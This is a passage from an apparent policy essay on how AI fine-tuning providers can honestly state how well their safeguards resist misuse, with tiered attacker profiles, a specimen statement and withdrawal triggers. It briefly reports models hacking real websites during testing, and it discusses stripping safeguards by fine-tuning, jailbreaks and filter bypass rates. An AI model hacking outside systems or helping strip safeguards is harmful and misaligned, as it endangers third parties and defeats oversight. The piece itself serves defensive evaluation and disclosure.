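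Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* goes further. Under the label "Safe and secure", it says that training data stays within the customer's AWS environment and that the tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 models' "low risk of harmful outputs". The first point concerns the customer's privacy. The second is at best a Tier 0 claim, and a reader could easily take it to cover customers who want harmful outputs. A provider could separate the two:

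> We encrypt your training data, and other customers cannot read it. In March 2027, we tested 200 models that customers had tuned for ordinary work. On average, they answered 3% of our harmful requests, compared with 2% for the original model. These figures do not cover customers who try to remove the safeguards.

**"Cannot be misused"** is false if one person succeeds. In the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten training examples were enough, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Some companies already avoid this kind of wording. Anthropic writes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards on one of its recent models is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which is better. But something that is extremely difficult for a student may be an ordinary week's work for a specialist. A repair would include the people and their effort:

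> People can misuse this service. In our latest test, the fastest of five specialists needed 34 hours to do so.

**"Blocks 99% of attacks"** contains a number, but it doesn't specify which attacks or how often an attacker can try. Suppose the provider tested 12 published methods 25 times each and stopped 297 of the 300 jobs. If the three failures all came from one method, the checks stopped that method only 88% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, an attacker who used it would have a 92% chance of success. A reader who relied on the 99% figure would calculate 18%. The repaired statement should include the worst result:

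> In March 2027, our checks stopped 297 of 300 malicious training jobs, which used 12 published methods. The most successful method got past the checks in 3 of 25 attempts. Each customer can submit 20 jobs. The checks wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs.

The provider should, of course, try to block the successful method before publishing this.

### Would a tiered claim help attackers?

A criminal who reads that a service has resisted only Tier 1 attackers may decide it is an easy target. This worry is reasonable, since Zhipu chose which models to copy partly by how weak it thought their safeguards were. Security researchers have argued for decades about whether publishing weaknesses helps defenders more than attackers. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. A fine-tuning service has no such key,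 so keeping secret exactly what its filters detect may provide some protection.

A provider can publish how well its defences performed without explaining how to get past them. Researchers who find software flaws often make a similar compromise, called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the supplier first and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero normally gives suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same general principle with their December cryptography findings.

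AI companies also keep some details from attackers. Anthropic removes information about its current protections from its public safety roadmap but gives the full version to its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. A fine-tuning provider could publish its results and give the successful attack methods only to an outside auditor.

Coordinated disclosure works less well if the supplier can't fix the problem. Some weaknesses in fine-tuning defences may be impossible to fix, because filters that check one example at a time have fundamental limits. Delaying publication briefly would then only postpone the same decision. If the named harm is severe, the provider should restrict the service before publishing a bad result.

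Companies can also withhold too much. Anthropic had Claude review a draft of its August risk report. According to The Next Web, Claude objected that the company had completely redacted an important incident when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticism fair. The auditor of a fine-tuning service should likewise be free to say publicly that the provider has withheld too much.

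### False comfort and weak defences

Another objection is that busy readers will remember "95% confident" and forget the attacker's budget, as they probably will if the budget is in a footnote. Exact figures can also sound more complete than they are. Security failures at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In August it disclosed that it had found three incidents in which its models hacked real websites, according to thezvi. A follow-up letter from US Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the review covered, or whether these were the only incidents.

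A tiered claim reduces this problem if its limits are in the same sentence as its result. The provider could also check whether readers understand the claim by showing it to 50 customers and asking whether it covers a chemist with $30,000. If many say yes, the provider should rewrite the claim, even if every word is accurate.

The objection that tiers excuse weak defences is harder to answer. A provider could test against Tier 1, publish the result and decide it had done enough, even for a model that would be very dangerous in the hands of a Tier 3 group. A tiered claim can't prevent this, because it doesn't establish how strong the defences need to be. Regulators and large customers have to set that minimum, and it should rise with the model's capabilities. But they can't set it sensibly while providers say only that their safeguards are "strong". With a tiered claim, a hospital could at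 least refuse to buy a service tested only against beginners.

### A specimen statement

> This statement covers supervised fine-tuning of Model M from 1 March to 31 May 2027, and only help with chemical weapons. It concerns attackers who are beginners in chemistry, use published methods, and have one account, $1,000, 20 jobs and five days. We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20 of them would get a tuned model that completes over a tenth of our test tasks. In February, 59 outside testers tried within these limits, and all failed. Five specialists with $30,000 each also tried, and the fastest succeeded in 34 hours, so we claim no resistance to skilled individuals. We also claim none to organised groups or states, because we haven't tested against them. Serving filters were on in every test. We screen every dataset and test every tuned model, except those of 12 vetted customers, whom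 this statement excludes. An outside auditor holds the full results and may repeat any test without notice.

The specialists' test would add at most $210,000, assuming each specialist works 15 days at $800 a day. The two tests would cost a total of up to $505,000, or about $2 million a year if the provider repeated them every three months. A small provider might prefer to offer only weak models and rely on the capability statement.

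The specimen is most fragile where the specialists succeeded. Even if the provider has blocked the method they used, someone else may find a similar one and post it. The provider should withdraw the statement before 31 May if any of these events occurs:

- Somebody publishes a working method that a beginner could follow within the stated limits, or sells one for less than $1,000. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, which would also help a provider notice this.
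- A repeat test fails, or an auditor finds that graders missed a success in the original one.
- The provider changes the model, training method, job limit, checks or filters.
- A training job turns up without a record of both checks, and its customer isn't one of the 12 exceptions.
- Somebody who isn't one of the 12 exempt customers gets hold of their access.
- A new AI assistant that costs less than $1,000 to use lets beginners do what the specialists did.
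- Somebody uses a tuned model to get serious help with a chemical weapon, even if that person is outside Tier 1. The provider then has to find out whether a Tier 1 attacker could have done the same.
- The auditor loses access to the service or no longer supports the claim.

Some changes shouldn't matter, such as a new customer price list that leaves the cost of a training job the same. The provider can list these in advance. Similarly, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) set conditions under which the report would also cover a later model, and Claude Opus 4.1 met them.

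The provider should also agree to the triggers before it knows whether they will be inconvenient. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules require it to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system is within the accepted level of risk. But thezvi expects that a company would change its risk threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. A fine-tuning provider would be tempted to do the same if an undocumented training job turned out to be harmless, such as one using a bakery's product list. The auditor should therefore be able to announce a withdrawal without the provider's permission. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it kept some of this independence by saying it would publish another review if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinions.

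The provider has to withdraw the statement quickly, because a Tier 1 attacker needs only a few days. Anthropic's August report, by comparison, covered events only up to a month before publication. On the day the provider confirms a trigger, it should mark the statement as withdrawn, as the HAWK team did with its claim. If the harm is as serious as chemical weapons, it should also stop accepting new training jobs until it has worked out whether beginners can now succeed.
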